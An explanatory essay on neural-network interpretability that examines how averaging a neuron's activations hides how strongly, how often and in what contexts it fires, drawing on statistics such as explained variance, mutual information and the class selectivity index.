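# What is lost when a neuron is summarised by its average activation

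## Neurons, activations and averages

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The unit that produces one number in that list is a neuron, and the number it produces on a given input is its activation. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks reach their outputs, often want to describe what a single neuron does. A very common way is to average its activations over many inputs. If a neuron averages 2.0 on the word "bank" and close to zero on most other words, someone will probably describe it as a "bank" neuron. Whether that is a good description depends on the individual activations that were averaged.

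### What a neuron outputs

Feucht and Bau (2024) give a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*. A neuron receives three activations from the previous layer (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) and multiplies them by its own three weights (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01). The products add up to 0.666. The neuron then applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its activation is 0.666. A second neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a sum of about −3.02 and outputs zero.

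A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes an activation for every neuron at every token, so a single neuron yields a row of numbers as long as the text. Here is such a row, with invented numbers:

| Token | the | bank | near | the | river | bank | flooded | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

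The token "bank" occurs twice and the activation differs by a factor of nine. The difference comes from the context, meaning the input that surrounds the token. (In models of the GPT type only the earlier text can affect an activation, so "river" can influence the second "bank" and not the first.)

One number in the row is negative. ReLU never outputs a negative number, but many current models use other functions. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes the gated neurons used in model families such as Llama and OLMo. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, x_gate and x_in, and outputs Swish(x_gate) · x_in, where Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. Since x_in can have either sign, the activation can be a large negative number as easily as a large positive one.

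Researchers use the word "neuron" in slightly different ways. Gerstner and Schütze mean a hidden dimension inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token position separately. *TopK Language Models* (2025) applies the word to any component of a layer's hidden vector. Usage varies more for images. A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights across an image and gets one number at each location. These numbers form a grid called a feature map, and the part of the network that produces it is a channel. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in the map. Because a channel outputs a grid, researchers who treat it as a neuron first have to reduce the grid to one number, usually by taking the mean or the maximum.

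### The conditional mean

Most of this work uses a conditional mean, written E[a | c], which is the average activation a over all cases that share some property c. It has three common forms, which differ in what c is.

For text, c is normally the token. A token's average is the sum of the neuron's activations at every occurrence of the token, divided by the number of occurrences. In the sentence above, "bank" gets (0.4 + 3.6) / 2 = 2.0 and "the" gets 0.1. Doing this for the whole vocabulary gives a token lookup table. The result depends on the texts as well as on the neuron. If nine out of ten occurrences of "bank" in a corpus concern money and have an activation of 0.4, and the tenth has 3.6, the average for the same network drops from 2.0 to 0.72.

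For image classifiers, c is the class. If a neuron outputs 1.0, 2.0 and 6.0 on three photographs of ski resorts, its mean for that class is 3.0. Researchers then compare the means of different classes, for instance with the class selectivity index, which compares the class with the highest mean to all the others.

In the third form, c is a single image and the average is taken over locations. A feature map with the four values 0.0, 0.0, 0.4 and 3.6 has a mean of 1.0. This average is often an unnoticed step in computing a class mean, because each image's feature map must be reduced to one number before averaging over images. A "mean activation for ski resorts" may therefore be an average of averages.

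### Why researchers average

There is a respectable statistical reason. Suppose someone has to guess an activation knowing only c, and pays the square of the error. For any guess g, the expected cost is

E[(a − g)² | c] = Var(a | c) + (g − E[a | c])².

The variance term measures how much the activation varies among the cases that share c, and it does not depend on g. The other term is zero exactly when g equals the conditional mean, so the conditional mean is the best single guess. For "bank", a guess of 2.0 gives an average squared error of 2.56, and a guess of 3.6 gives 5.12.

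The guess of 2.0 is best only in a limited sense. It is off by 1.6 both times, and the neuron never output 2.0. It is the single best guess only under squared error; under absolute error, every guess from 0.4 to 3.6 does equally well. It is also best only when nothing except c is known. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small whose activation depends on the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. For a neuron like that, the average on a word common to both varieties would combine its different activations in the two contexts.

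Averages also take little storage. Gerstner and Schütze run their model on slightly more than 20 million tokens, which produces 20 million activations for each neuron. A table with one average for each of some 50,000 vocabulary tokens is about 400 times smaller. The raw activations don't have to be stored either, since a running sum and a count are enough to compute an average. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that handles both images and text, updates its statistics as the activations stream past. It keeps raw values only for three layers and for a subset of 24 samples, to check the running statistics against an exact computation.

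Finally, a sorted table is easy to read. The toy neuron's table has "bank" at 2.0, "river" at 0.8 and "the" at 0.1, and a reader can within seconds form a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to.

OpenAI published lists of this kind in 2023 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of its GPT-2 language model. They accompanied *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which describes having GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron and scoring it by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. OpenAI put the number of neurons at 307,200. According to the project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, the files give the tokens with the highest average activations for individual neurons, together with those averages. Because the files contain only the top of the ranking, a token's absence shows only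 that its average was lower. Bills and colleagues treated token lookup as a baseline, and one of them, Dan Mossing, found many of the less trivial neurons, such as "simile neurons", by comparing against such baselines.

### The tuning curve

Neuroscientists averaged responses long before anyone did it to language models. To find out which pitch a neuron in the brain responds to, an experimenter plays tones of several frequencies many times over, counts the spikes (electrical pulses) that follow each tone, and plots the average count against frequency to get a tuning curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define the tuning curve as the conditional mean E[r | θ], the expected response r given the stimulus θ. They call it a useful first-order description and warn against mistaking it for a mechanism. Mark Humphries, in The Transmitter's *Averaging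 is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, objects more strongly that neurons never receive averages, only the spikes arriving at that moment. His main example is a theory of decision-making built on neurons whose average firing climbs steadily while an animal weighs the evidence. Suppose a neuron's firing jumps from 0 to 1 on each of four trials, after one, two, three and four seconds respectively. The average over the four trials also climbs steadily, although firing doesn't climb gradually on any of them. Humphries reports that on single trials some neurons look more like steps and others more like ramps. The objection does not hold everywhere. Tlaie, Shapcott and colleagues (2024), in *What does the mean mean?*, tested whether single responses correlate more with the average for their own stimulus than with the average for another one. In mice that had learned to detect direct stimulation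 of the cortex, they clearly did. In a freer visual task, the difference between the two correlations, which can range from −2 to 2, rarely exceeded 0.1.

The critics' worry about averaging is more pressing for artificial networks than for brains. *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* (Williams and Linderman, 2021) describes the variation between trials as a mixture of intrinsic noise and real changes in the animal's state, such as shifts of attention, so a neuroscientist can hope that averaging removes mostly noise. A language model that receives the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from rounding. When a neuron's activation on "bank" varies from one text to another, the variation therefore comes from the context, and averaging discards part of what the neuron computes.

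### Averages and top-activating examples

The other common shortcut is to list the inputs on which a neuron's activation is highest. Feucht and Bau trace one version to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed starting from an arbitrary input and adjusting it step by step until it maximised the activation. More often, researchers run the network on a dataset and keep the inputs that produce the highest activations. For the toy neuron, the list would begin with the second "bank", shown in its sentence, so a reader would see that the neuron's activation has something to do with rivers, which the average of 2.0 doesn't show.

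A conditional mean starts from a property of the input and gives the average activation, while a top list starts from high activations and gives the inputs that produced them. The same contrast exists in neuroscience, where *A computational investigation of the relationships between single-neuron and network dynamics* (2017) presents the tuning curve alongside the spike-triggered average, which is the average stimulus that came before a spike. The two directions are easy to confuse, but a neuron whose ten top examples all contain "bank" may still stay near zero on almost every "bank" in the corpus.

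A neuron's average activation includes every occurrence, even weak ones, but merges them into one number and loses their contexts. A list of the neuron's strongest activations keeps the contexts but omits everything below a cutoff. In one line of image work that Feucht and Bau describe, the cutoff was each channel's top 1 per cent, which leaves 99 per cent of its activations out of the description.

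Gerstner and Schütze give an example of what can be lost, using a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights push the model towards the word "again". In 67.7 per cent of cases x_gate was positive and x_in negative, so the activation was negative. Where both were positive, they found no obvious pattern. The strongest activation fell on "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". In the 17.34 per cent of cases where both were negative, the activation was also positive, and the largest of these activations often fell where "again" was a plausible next word, for example on "once". But Swish never drops below about −0.28, so these activations tend to be small, and a list of the largest positive activations fills up with cases where both were positive. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that such a list would have missed the pattern. An average over all cases would very likely have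 missed it too, since it adds positive and negative activations together.

### What an average leaves open

We can't tell from a neuron's average activation how strongly it fires on any given occasion. The average of 2.0 for "bank" could come from a neuron that outputs 2.0 every time or from one that alternates between 0.4 and 3.6. We also can't tell how often the neuron fires, since an activation of 20 on one occurrence in ten, with zero on the rest, gives 2.0 as well. The signs of individual activations are lost too. The values 5 and −1 also average 2.0, and a neuron that alternates between 3 and −3 has the same average as one that never fires. Nor can we tell where the neuron fires. The toy neuron averages 0.6 over the whole sentence, and we couldn't work out from that average that three quarters of the total came from the sixth token.

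## Computing an average and measuring what it leaves out

By storing two more numbers per token, a researcher can tell a steady neuron from an erratic one with the same average. Several earlier choices change the average itself, so researchers who choose differently will get different tables from the same neuron.

### From corpus to table

The first step is to choose a corpus, which determines the contexts in which each token occurs and how often it occurs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. This gives an average of about 2,000 occurrences for each of some 50,000 vocabulary entries, though common words occur far more often and rare ones only a handful of times. Another choice is whether to include special tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond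 to the marker at the beginning of a sequence. Such a neuron has one very high entry in its table if the corpus includes the marker, but may appear to do nothing if it doesn't.

The average can be taken over values before or after the nonlinearity (ReLU or a similar function). Suppose the weighted sums on five occurrences of a token are −3, −3, −3, −3 and 5. Their average is −1.4. After ReLU the values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, with an average of 1. Applying ReLU to −1.4 gives 0, so the first average doesn't determine the second. Gurnee and colleagues computed their means before the nonlinearity. The neurons that had close counterparts in separately trained models typically had a strongly negative mean and an occasional large positive value, as in this example. Later layers receive only the values after the nonlinearity, so those better describe what the neuron passes on.

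An average also depends on whether zeros are included. The average of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 is 1 if zeros count and 5 if they don't. Both numbers are legitimate, and the first equals the second times the fraction of non-zero cases (5 × 0.2). The choice matters most in sparse models. *TopK Language Models* proposes an architecture in which most layers keep only the 64 largest components of a hidden vector and set the rest to zero. With 1,024 or 2,048 components, at least about 94 or 97 per cent of the values are zero. For a neuron that is active as often as the average one, the mean without zeros is therefore at least 16 or 32 times the mean with them. GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, almost never outputs exactly zero, so leaving out inactive cases requires a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as active when its value was above zero. The calculations below include zeros.

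Grouping activations by token requires deciding whether to merge variants of the same word. A common word often has four tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, because it can appear with or without a capital and with or without a preceding space. Gurnee and colleagues found that some neurons respond differently to these variants and others don't, so merging the variants can hide a real difference. The current token may also be the wrong property to group by. After finding a neuron that seemed to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma, they shifted their labels by one position and found many more neurons of this kind, mostly in layers 4 to 6. A table of averages for each current token would have made those neurons look erratic.

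The last step is to average within each group and record the spread. The spread needs only one more running total per token besides the count n and the sum S, namely the sum Q of the squared activations. The variance is then Q/n − (S/n)². (When the mean is large compared with the spread, this subtraction loses precision, and a running update of the squared deviations is safer.)

Readers can use the count to judge how far to trust the mean. If a neuron outputs 5 on a token in one context out of five and 0 otherwise, its true mean for that token is 1 and its variance is 4. The standard error of the mean is 0.2 with 100 independent occurrences and 0.9 with five. With only five, there is also a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that the neuron never fires and the table shows 0.

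### Dividing by the wrong count

The divisor for each token has to be the number of times that token occurs. *TopK Language Models* contains a formula that uses a different one. The aim is to measure how narrowly a neuron responds, and the calculation starts with a value for each token d:

μ_d = (1/N) · Σ h(i), summed over the positions i where the token is d.

Here h(i) is the neuron's activation at position i. The next step converts the μ_d values into proportions, p_d = μ_d / Σ μ_d′, and the last computes their entropy, −Σ p_d log p_d. Entropy is low when a few tokens account for most of the total, so a low value should indicate a selective neuron. The paper describes μ_d as the mean response to token d but defines N as the total number of tokens in the corpus, so dividing by N gives the mean response multiplied by the token's relative frequency.

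Suppose a corpus consists of 900 occurrences of "the" and 100 of "zebra", and take two neurons whose output on each word never varies:

| Output on "the" | Output on "zebra" | Entropy from true means | Entropy from the published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 9 | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bit |

The formula makes the unselective neuron look selective because "the" is common, and makes the one that strongly prefers "zebra" look unselective because "zebra" is rare. N cancels when the values become proportions, so p_d is the share of the neuron's summed activation that falls on token d. That share can be worth knowing, but it combines how strongly the neuron responds to the token with how often the token occurs.

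This may be an error only in the notation, not in the code. If the code follows the formula, the paper's main comparison could still hold. It reports an average token entropy of roughly 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers of an ordinary model and 6 to 7 in the sparse layers of the new one, and frequency would affect both models alike if they were run on the same text. The individual values would still be hard to interpret. The ordinary model's hidden components can also be negative. A negative sum can produce a negative "proportion", which has no logarithm, and the paper gives no rule for such cases. A Japanese-language version of *TopK Language Models* from March 2026 omits token entropy but keeps a related measure of how similar in meaning a neuron's high-average tokens are. That measure starts from a mean activation per token, but this version gives no formula for the mean.

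### Splitting the variance

Once a table has the right means, the stored variances show how much it leaves out. Write m(c) for the conditional mean E[a | c], the table's entry for property c. The distance of any activation from the overall mean has two parts:

a − E[a] = (a − m(c)) + (m(c) − E[a]).

Square both sides and average over all cases. This produces the average of each squared part plus twice the average of their product. Within a single group the second part is a constant and the first averages to zero, so the product averages to zero in every group and drops out. What remains is the law of total variance:

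Var(a) = Var(E[a | c]) + E[Var(a | c)].

The first term on the right is the variance between groups, which the table keeps. The second is the average variance within groups, which the table loses. The explained share of variance is the first term divided by the total:

explained share = Var(E[a | c]) / Var(a) = 1 − E[Var(a | c)] / Var(a).

Statisticians call this quantity eta squared. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (Campbell and Lakens, 2019) defines it the same way for experiments with several groups of participants. Gurnee and colleagues used the version for a yes/no property, such as whether a token contains a digit, in several hundred automatic tests to sort neurons into families.

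Suppose two tokens, A and B, are equally common. On A the neuron outputs 0 in 80 per cent of contexts and 5 in the other 20 per cent. On B it always outputs 0. Its lookup table contains a 1 for A and a 0 for B, and the overall mean is 0.5. The average squared activation is 0.5 × 0.2 × 25 = 2.5, so the total variance is 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25. The two table entries each lie 0.5 from the overall mean, so the variance between tokens is 0.25. The variance is 4 within A and 0 within B, which averages to 2. A second neuron that always outputs 1 on A and 0 on B has the same lookup table.

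| | Fires on one A in five | Outputs 1 on every A |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (A, B) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Total variance | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance between tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average variance within tokens | 2 | 0 |
| Explained share | 11% | 100% |
| Correlation of activation with table entry | 0.33 | 1 |

The table completely describes the second neuron but loses eight ninths of the first neuron's variance. A reader who has only the table cannot tell the two neurons apart.

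The correlation in the last row is the square root of the explained share. This follows because the leftover part a − m(c) is uncorrelated with m(c), so the covariance of a with m(c) equals the variance of m(c). The correlation makes the loss look smaller than the explained share does, so a reader who sees a correlation of 0.33 should square it before judging the table. No description of the first neuron that mentions only the current token can produce predictions that correlate with its activations above 0.33.

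A token can matter even when its explained share is low. The first neuron fires only on A, but whether it fires on a given occurrence of A depends on something else in the context.

The explained share also depends on how common the tokens are. If A makes up a fraction β of the corpus, the explained share for the first neuron is (1 − β)/(5 − β). This is close to 20 per cent when A is rare, 11 per cent when A is half the corpus and 2.4 per cent when A is nine tenths of it, although the neuron's responses to A and B do not change. Campbell and Lakens list a similar assumption for their own test, that the groups have the same proportions in the data as in the population of interest. An explained share computed on legal documents may therefore be wrong for chat transcripts, even if the neuron responds to each token the same way in both.

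### Token and position in translation models

An early use of this measure on language comes from Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained 18 models on United Nations documents, most of them to translate from English into another language. The models were LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, and a "neuron" here is one of the 500 components of the encoder's top hidden vector. Bau and colleagues wanted to know which neurons mattered without deciding in advance what to look for. One of their rankings, MaxCorr, scores a neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. For the neurons at the top, they calculated how much variance disappears when one knows the word's position in the sentence, and how much when one knows the word. These are the ten highest-ranked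 neurons in an English-Spanish model:

| Neuron | Explained by position | Explained by token |
|---|---|---|
| 464 | 92% | 10% |
| 342 | 88% | 7.9% |
| 260 | 0.71% | 94% |
| 49 | 11% | 6.1% |
| 124 | 77% | 48% |
| 394 | 0.38% | 22% |
| 228 | 0.38% | 96% |
| 133 | 0.14% | 87% |
| 221 | 1% | 30% |
| 90 | 0.49% | 28% |

A token lookup table would describe neurons 260, 228 and 133 well. It would be nearly useless for 464 and 342, which depend mostly on the word's position. Neurons 49, 394, 221 and 90 fit neither description, as no share in those rows exceeds 30 per cent. Neuron 221 may be responding to grammar. In what appears to be the same model, a neuron with that number distinguished the beginning, inside and outside of noun phrases with 79 per cent accuracy.

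The kind of neuron that ranked highest depended a good deal on the ranking method. MinCorr scores a neuron by the weakest of its best matches in the other models, and position explained at least 63 per cent for eight of its top ten neurons. A third method measures how well all the neurons of another model together predict a given one, and the token explained 83 per cent or more for seven of its top ten. A fourth ranks combinations of neurons, and the token explained more than position did for nine of its top ten. Bau and colleagues suggest that information about the word is often spread over several neurons, while position is simple enough to fit into a few.

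For neuron 124, the two columns add up to 125 per cent. This can happen when word and position are related (a full stop usually comes last), because each gets credit for variance that the other also explains. Word and position together can also explain more than the sum of their separate shares. Bau and colleagues show a neuron that responds strongly to numbers that open a sentence, but not to numbers elsewhere or to other opening words. Word or position alone would explain only part of its variance, and the pattern would appear only when grouping by both. However, this produces many more groups with fewer cases in each, and an explained share computed from small groups is too high.

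### Why small groups look informative

If a neuron's activations are unrelated to the token, and every token occurs five times in the corpus, the true conditional means are all equal. The computed means still differ, because each averages only five values, and the average of five independent values has one fifth of the variance of a single value. The variance of the lookup table's entries will therefore be about 20 per cent of the total, so the token will appear to explain about 20 per cent of the neuron's variance when it explains none.

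If a neuron's activation is unrelated to the token, the token averages are still expected to account for (J − 1)/(N − 1) of its variance, where J is the number of distinct tokens and N is the number of cases. For 10,000 tokens that occur five times each, this share is 9,999/49,999, or 20 per cent. It rises to about 50 per cent with two occurrences per token, and to 100 per cent with one, since every activation then equals its own average. With 100 million cases and 50,000 tokens, the share is a negligible 0.05 per cent. Grouping the same corpus by pairs of neighbouring tokens, or by token and position together, can make it large again because each group has fewer cases.

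Even in a huge corpus, the averages for rare tokens are noisy, and sorting the table by average puts overestimates at the top. If a thousand tokens each occur once, and the neuron behaves on them exactly as it does on A, about 200 of them will show an average of 5 and rank above A, whose average is 1. Requiring a minimum count per token avoids this but leaves out rare tokens.

The most direct remedy is to compute the table on one part of the corpus and test it on another. The held-out share is one minus the ratio of the table's average squared error on the new cases to the average squared error of always guessing the overall mean. For the unrelated neuron with five occurrences per token, the table's error is 1.2 times the variance, so the held-out share is about −20 per cent, which means the table predicts worse than the overall mean would. For small groups, the held-out share underestimates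 how much the token could explain, but it is a fair measure of how well this particular table predicts. The split should follow document boundaries, because words in the same article share a topic and so are not independent.

The alternative is to correct the share itself. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends either of two adjusted estimates, epsilon squared and omega squared. Epsilon squared subtracts the variation between groups that chance alone would produce:

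ε² = (SS_b − (J − 1) · MS_w) / SS_t.

Epsilon squared estimates the explained share as (SS_b − (J − 1)MS_w)/SS_t, where SS_b is the sum of squares between groups, SS_t is the total sum of squares, and MS_w is the sum of squares within groups divided by N − J, for N occurrences of J distinct tokens. Suppose 10,000 tokens with five occurrences each give an apparent explained share of 40 per cent, and set SS_t to 50,000. Then SS_b is 20,000, the sum of squares within groups is 30,000, and MS_w is 30,000/40,000 = 0.75. The estimate is (20,000 − 7,499)/50,000, or 25 per cent. Epsilon squared corresponds to the adjusted R² of regression in this kind of analysis, as *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* explains. Omega squared uses a slightly larger denominator, SS_t + MS_w, and also gives 25 per cent here.

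Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, says the difference between corrected and uncorrected values is typically small. That is reasonable for a psychology experiment with three or four groups, but a lookup table has thousands, and in the example the correction removes more than a third of the apparent effect. Campbell and Lakens add that both adjusted estimates are still somewhat biased. Their formulas also assume the same variance within every group, which is often untrue of neurons (here the variance is 4 on A and 0 on B). If a neuron varies more on rare tokens than on common ones, epsilon squared subtracts too little. Estimates from held-out data don't depend on that assumption. As a quick extra check, one can randomly shuffle the activations among the tokens and recompute the uncorrected share, which gives the level to expect by chance.

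### Dependence that leaves the means equal

We can add a token C to the running example that is as common as A and on which the neuron always outputs 1. The explained share between A and C is zero, since both means are 1. Yet we can always tell from the activation which of the two tokens occurred, because it is 1 on C and either 0 or 5 on A. The explained share doesn't capture this because it reflects only differences between means.

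Mutual information compares whole distributions:

I(a; c) = Σ p(a, c) log₂ [ p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c)) ].

The sum runs over all combinations of activation value and property. If the two are independent, p(a, c) equals p(a) p(c) everywhere, so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. Any dependence makes the sum positive, whether it lies in the mean, the spread, the sign or the frequency of firing. For A and C the result is one bit, the maximum for two equally common tokens. For A and B it is 0.11 bits, because an output of 0 leaves the token uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues used mutual information to find position neurons, whose activation depends on a token's position in the text.

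Measuring mutual information requires sorting the continuous activations into bins, and the choice of bins can determine the result. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 or 10 with equal probability on A, and 0.1 or 10.1 with equal probability on B. The mutual information is one bit with very fine bins, but zero with bins one unit wide that start at 0. The explained share is 0.01 per cent whatever the bins.

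Small samples inflate mutual information too. The excess is approximately (J − 1)(K − 1)/(2N) nats for J distinct tokens, K bins and N observations. With ten bins and 10,000 distinct tokens that each occur five times, this is about 1.3 bits, even for a neuron whose activation is independent of the token. The approximation is rough at such low counts, but the shuffling check also works here.

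## Lost information about how strongly a neuron fires

Claims that a neuron detects butterflies often rely on two averages, its mean activation on pictures of butterflies and its mean on all other pictures. These averages are weak evidence because they don't show how consistently the neuron responds to butterflies. A neuron that outputs 1 on every butterfly picture has the same mean on butterflies as one that outputs 5 on a fifth of them and 0 on the rest. If their means on other pictures also match, any score computed only from the two means will be the same for both neurons, even though the second doesn't respond to 80 per cent of butterfly pictures.

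The best-documented cases are image classifiers that researchers examined between 2018 and 2020. Those networks are now outdated, and we can learn little about current language models from their numbers, but the arithmetic behind the scores hasn't changed.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. They computed a unit's mean activation for each image class, after first averaging each feature map over its locations, and then took

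selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max).

Here μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_−max is the mean across the other classes. Later authors also call this index CCMAS. It is 0 when every class has the same mean and 1 when the unit is active for only one class. Both neurons in the example above score 1.

The index depends only on the ratio of the two means. A score of 0.5 means that the preferred class averages three times as much as the rest, and 0.9 means 19 times as much. Because "the rest" is an average over all the other classes, a strong response to one of them barely lowers the score when there are many classes. If a unit responds equally to k classes out of n and not at all to the others, its index is (n − k)/(n + k − 2). With 1,000 classes, responding to two classes gives a score of 0.998, and responding to 50 still gives 0.91. With ten classes, responding to two gives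 0.80. A score of 0.9 is therefore much easier to reach on a dataset with many classes, and scores from datasets with different numbers of classes aren't comparable.

The index can also understate how informative a unit is. Morcos and colleagues wrote that it is not a perfect measure of information, since a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score. For example, a unit that outputs 10 on every image from five of ten equally common classes, and 0 on the rest, has an index of only 0.38. Yet its activation carries one bit of information about the class, the most that any on/off output can carry. The neuron that fires on one A in five has an index of 1 but carries 0.11 bits.

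Morcos and colleagues used the index to test whether selective units matter more to a network than unselective ones. They studied a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the damage to the network's performance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing selective units there tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. They concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance, and that methods which study networks through highly selective units may mislead.

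Since the index can miss information, they repeated the experiments with mutual information instead. The results were similar but "a little less consistent", with some sign of a relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, so the main result is unlikely to be a quirk of the index. The two measures can still move in opposite directions. In the same study, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the selectivity of feature maps but raised their mutual information with the class.

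However, total loss may be a crude test of importance. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, in which removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes (not always the unit's preferred one), but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. In their own experiments, Leavitt and Morcos rewarded or penalised the selectivity index during training. In one network, a penalty that cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. These results show that convolutional image classifiers can do without much class selectivity, but Leavitt and Morcos tested no other kind of network.

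### The supposed butterfly detector

A unit may be unimportant to the network and still respond to butterflies. Gale and colleagues (2020), in a paper in the journal Vision Research, examined whether a high index justifies even this weaker claim. They worked with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and recorded activations on the 721,536 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. They looked at the last convolutional layer (conv5) and the two fully connected layers after it (fc6 and fc7), and scored the same units in several ways:

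| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | Compares the highest class mean with the mean on all other classes | Above 0.9 for 1,487 of the 2,239 units analysed in fc7 |
| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest activations that come from one class | Above 0.9 for 14 units in fc7 |
| Recall with perfect precision | Share of the class that activates the unit more than any image from another class does | At most 0.08 for any unit |
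| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-positive rate, at the threshold where the difference is largest | At most 0.91 for any unit |
| False alarms at that threshold | Share of the images above it that belong to other classes | At least 0.96 for every unit |

Two thirds of the fc7 units score above 0.9 on the index, but only 14 units do on precision. These results are compatible because, in a layer with many zeros and a dataset with 1,000 classes, a unit can respond strongly to dozens of classes and still exceed 0.9 on the index.

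Gale and colleagues' main example is unit fc6.1199. Its index was 0.92 and its precision 0.98, and by an earlier rule that required a precision above 0.75 it counted as a detector of Monarch butterflies. Its mean activation on the 1,241 butterfly images was 39.2. From this and the index we can work out its mean m on all the other images:

(39.2 − m) / (39.2 + m) = 0.92, so m = 39.2 × 0.08 / 1.92 ≈ 1.6.

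The mean activation was 39.2 for butterfly images and 1.6 for everything else. (The paper's discussion gives the index as 0.93, which would make the second mean, m, about 1.4.) Individual activations for butterfly images were spread over the whole range from 0 to the maximum of 95 instead of clustering around 40, and 72 of these images, or 5.8 per cent, had an activation of exactly zero.

The average of 1.6 for the other images also combines many zeros with much larger activations. The unit output zero on 596,734 images in total, including about 83 per cent of the non-butterfly images. The remaining 17 per cent must therefore average about 9.5. If we leave out the zeros from both groups, butterflies average 41.6, other images average 9.5, and the index falls from 0.92 to about 0.63.

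The zeros raise the index because a mean is the fraction of non-zero cases times their average strength. Butterflies activated this unit 5.5 times as often as other images did, and 4.4 times as strongly when they did. The index is based on the product, a ratio of 24. A unit that fired equally hard on both kinds of image could reach the same ratio by firing on 96 per cent of butterflies and 4 per cent of other images, or on only 2.4 per cent of butterflies and 0.1 per cent of other images. Leavitt and Morcos mention an extreme version, a unit that is silent on the vast majority of inputs and only weakly active on the others. They checked their own networks and found that most units were active on at least 80 per cent of inputs.

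Precision has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the images that activate a neuron most. Of the 60 images that activated fc6.1199 most, 59 were butterflies, a precision of 0.98. On average, 60 random images would contain about 0.1 butterflies, so the neuron's strongest activations do favour butterflies. But those 59 are only 5 per cent of the 1,241 butterflies, and the precision does not show how the neuron responded to the other 1,182.

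Another of their examples shows that a unit can have a high mean for a class even when none of its top images belong to that class. A unit in GoogLeNet, another classifier trained on ImageNet, averaged 72.5 on buses and 22.8 on other images, which gives an index of 0.52. Its precision for buses was zero, because its strongest activations came from images of other things. Gale and colleagues picked this unit because an earlier study had rated it highly as a bus detector, using a method that compares where in the image a unit is active with where the object is. Class means don't measure that overlap, but they are evidence against calling the unit a bus detector in the ordinary sense.

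They also showed paid volunteers images that an algorithm had generated to activate each unit strongly, and asked whether they saw a common object. In conv5, at least 80 per cent of the viewers saw one for only 4.3 per cent of units, and the object never matched the class with the highest mean. The volunteers saw dogs in one unit's images, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its highest class mean was for monitors. The match rate was 19 per cent in fc6 and reached 95 per cent only in the output layer, whose units are explicitly tied to classes by training.

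### False alarms when the class is rare

The most striking number in this critique is that over 99 per cent of the images above fc6.1199's best threshold were not butterflies. This sounds fatal to the detector claim, but the number depends heavily on how rare butterflies are in the dataset. Let h be the hit rate (the share of butterflies above the threshold), f the false-positive rate (the share of other images above it), and π the share of butterflies among all images. The share of false alarms among the images above the threshold is

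f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + hπ].

Informedness is h − f, which was 0.82 for this unit. Suppose, for illustration, that h was 92 per cent and f was 10 per cent. If we keep the unit and the threshold fixed and change only the mix of images, we get:

| Butterflies in the dataset | False alarms among images above threshold | Informedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17% (as in the study) | 98% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 49% | 0.82 |
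| 50% | 10% | 0.82 |

Only 1,241 of the 721,536 images show butterflies, so a unit with this hit rate would have to stay below the threshold on more than 99.8 per cent of the other images to produce more hits than false alarms. Gale and colleagues suggest that one reasonable meaning of "object detector" is, roughly, a unit that produces more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The second condition is far harder to meet with 1,000 classes than with two.

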